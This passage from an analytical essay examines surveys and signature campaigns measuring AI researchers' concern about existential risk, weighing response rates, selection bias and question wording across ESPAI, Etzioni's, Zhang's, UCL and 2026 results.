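Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell published a rebuttal the same year, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and noted that Müller and Bostrom had asked about its effects directly. They were right, since a fellow who expected superintelligence in 40 years and thought it might destroy humanity would have counted among the unconcerned 92.5%.

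This combination was common among respondents to the 2016 wave of ESPAI. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2061, 45 years away, which was much like the fellows' timelines, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

Etzioni's response rate was almost twice that of ESPAI's first wave, which makes his results less vulnerable to nonresponse bias. The 74 respondents who chose one of the last two answers were 38% of all fellows, so if every fellow had responded, the share choosing those answers would have been between 38% and 97%. But even a response rate of 100% would not have shown how many fellows were worried, because Etzioni did not ask them that. Only the 25% of respondents who answered "never" gave an answer that implies superintelligence is no threat.

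### Surveys that asked nearly the same question

The following table compares these results with Zhang's 2019 survey:

| Survey | People invited | Response rate | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of preprints | 4% or 7.6% | Greatest worry | 3% existential risk |
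| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI fellows | 41% | Arrival of superintelligence | 92.5% more than 25 years away or never |
| Zhang's survey, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 19.8% | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median 2% |

Zhang's survey is a better test of ESPAI than the other two, because it covered the same conferences as the 2016 and 2022 waves and asked nearly the same question. Its median was 2%, compared with 5% in both of those waves. Opinion could have dipped in 2019 and recovered by 2022, but small differences in wording or in who answered seem more likely to have caused the gap.

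A small difference in selection could put the medians of ESPAI and Zhang's survey on different sides of 5%. This would happen if, for example, 52% of ESPAI's respondents and 45% of Zhang's answered 5% or more. A selection ratio 1.3 times as high in one survey as in the other could produce that difference. This is a reason to treat the median as "a few percent" rather than exactly 5%, though it doesn't show which survey was closer to the truth.

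### The November 2026 survey

The newest result is from 7 November 2026, when Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle concluded that unease about its pace was no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

Judging this result requires the same facts as for ESPAI, including who ran the survey, whom they invited, how the invitation was worded and what the response rate was. Without them, "more than half" describes only the people who answered. If 55% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping, a selection ratio of just over 1.2 would be enough to undermine the claim that most researchers agree. If 60% did, the ratio would need to be 1.5.

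Recruitment could matter most. Suppose safety campaigners are 5% of the field and all of them want a slowdown, as do 35% of other researchers. The true share who want a slowdown is about 38%. If the organisers sent private invitations and campaigners were twice as likely to answer as other researchers, the result would be 41%. If they posted an open link that spread through safety groups, so that campaigners were ten times as likely to answer, the result would be 57%.

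The 35% in this example comes from ESPAI. According to The Decoder, about 35% of respondents in October 2023 wanted slower AI progress, while 27% were happy with the current speed. The "much faster" group, at 15.6%, was three times the size of the "much slower" group. In the UCL survey the following summer, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

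If only the mix of respondents had changed since 2023, turning 35% into a bare majority would require a selection ratio of about 1.9. That is possible but high for a survey with private invitations. A real change of opinion is at least as plausible, given how far AI has advanced in three years. Differences in wording may also have contributed. ESPAI asked about AI progress in general and had no option for stopping it, and someone can want faster progress in medical AI while wanting the frontier companies to slow down.

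### What signatures can show

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 28 July it had 1,134 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later reached 1,171.

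A count of signatures gives the minimum number of people who agree with a statement, but not the share who agree. If 5,000 employees had the chance to sign, 23% signed. The share falls to 6% if 20,000 had the chance, and to below 1% if every employee of Google and Meta is counted. Some of the people who didn't sign never heard of the statement, and others may have worried about their jobs or disliked a particular phrase, so not all of them were opponents. People also can't answer "no" to a statement, so the count includes only those who agree.

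It is also hard to say exactly what the signers agree on. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signers want the option of slowing down, not necessarily a slowdown now, and the statement includes no probability of extinction. In the published comments, one OpenAI employee describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while a Google researcher stresses governance and the public interest.

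The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so concern is not confined to junior staff or to one company. This makes it more plausible that ESPAI misses some worried people at frontier companies, though it doesn't show that people there are more worried on average than other researchers.

In ESPAI, about 1,030 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and that count is a similar minimum. But ESPAI also recorded about 1,670 who gave it a lower chance, and its organisers know how many people didn't answer.

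### The direction and size of each bias

In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. The table shows how each suspected bias might affect that figure, where "too high" means the survey overstates concern. The biases with measured response gaps are small and partly cancel out. The larger ones are conjectures, and most of those about who answered point towards overstatement. The sizes can't simply be added because some groups overlap. For example, safety researchers are also interested in the future of AI.

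| Suspected bias | Effect on the 38% | Rough size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who left early or skipped the question | Too high | At most 1 point | Number missing measured, their views assumed |
| Fewer women | Too high | At most 1.4 points | Measured |
| Fewer people with long careers | Too high | Under half a point | Partly measured |
| Fewer people who studied in Asia | Too low | About 1 point | Response gap measured, size estimated |
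| More people interested in AI's future | Too high | 1 to 7 points | Conjectured from other surveys |
| More AI safety researchers | Too high | Up to 5 points | Conjectured |
| Refusals by sceptics | Too high | About 3 points | Conjectured from two of twelve replies |
| Refusals by people who want AI slowed | Too low | Unknown | Conjectured, no known cases |
| Dislike of the organisers or funders | Probably too high | Unknown | Conjectured |
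| Fewer frontier company staff among responders | Too low | About half a point | Conjectured from the measured gap for industry |
| Frontier company staff without papers not invited | Too low | Perhaps 6 points | Conjectured |
| AI ethics conferences not included | Probably too high | At most 2 points | Conjectured |
| More optimists about AI's potential | Unclear | Unknown | Conjectured |
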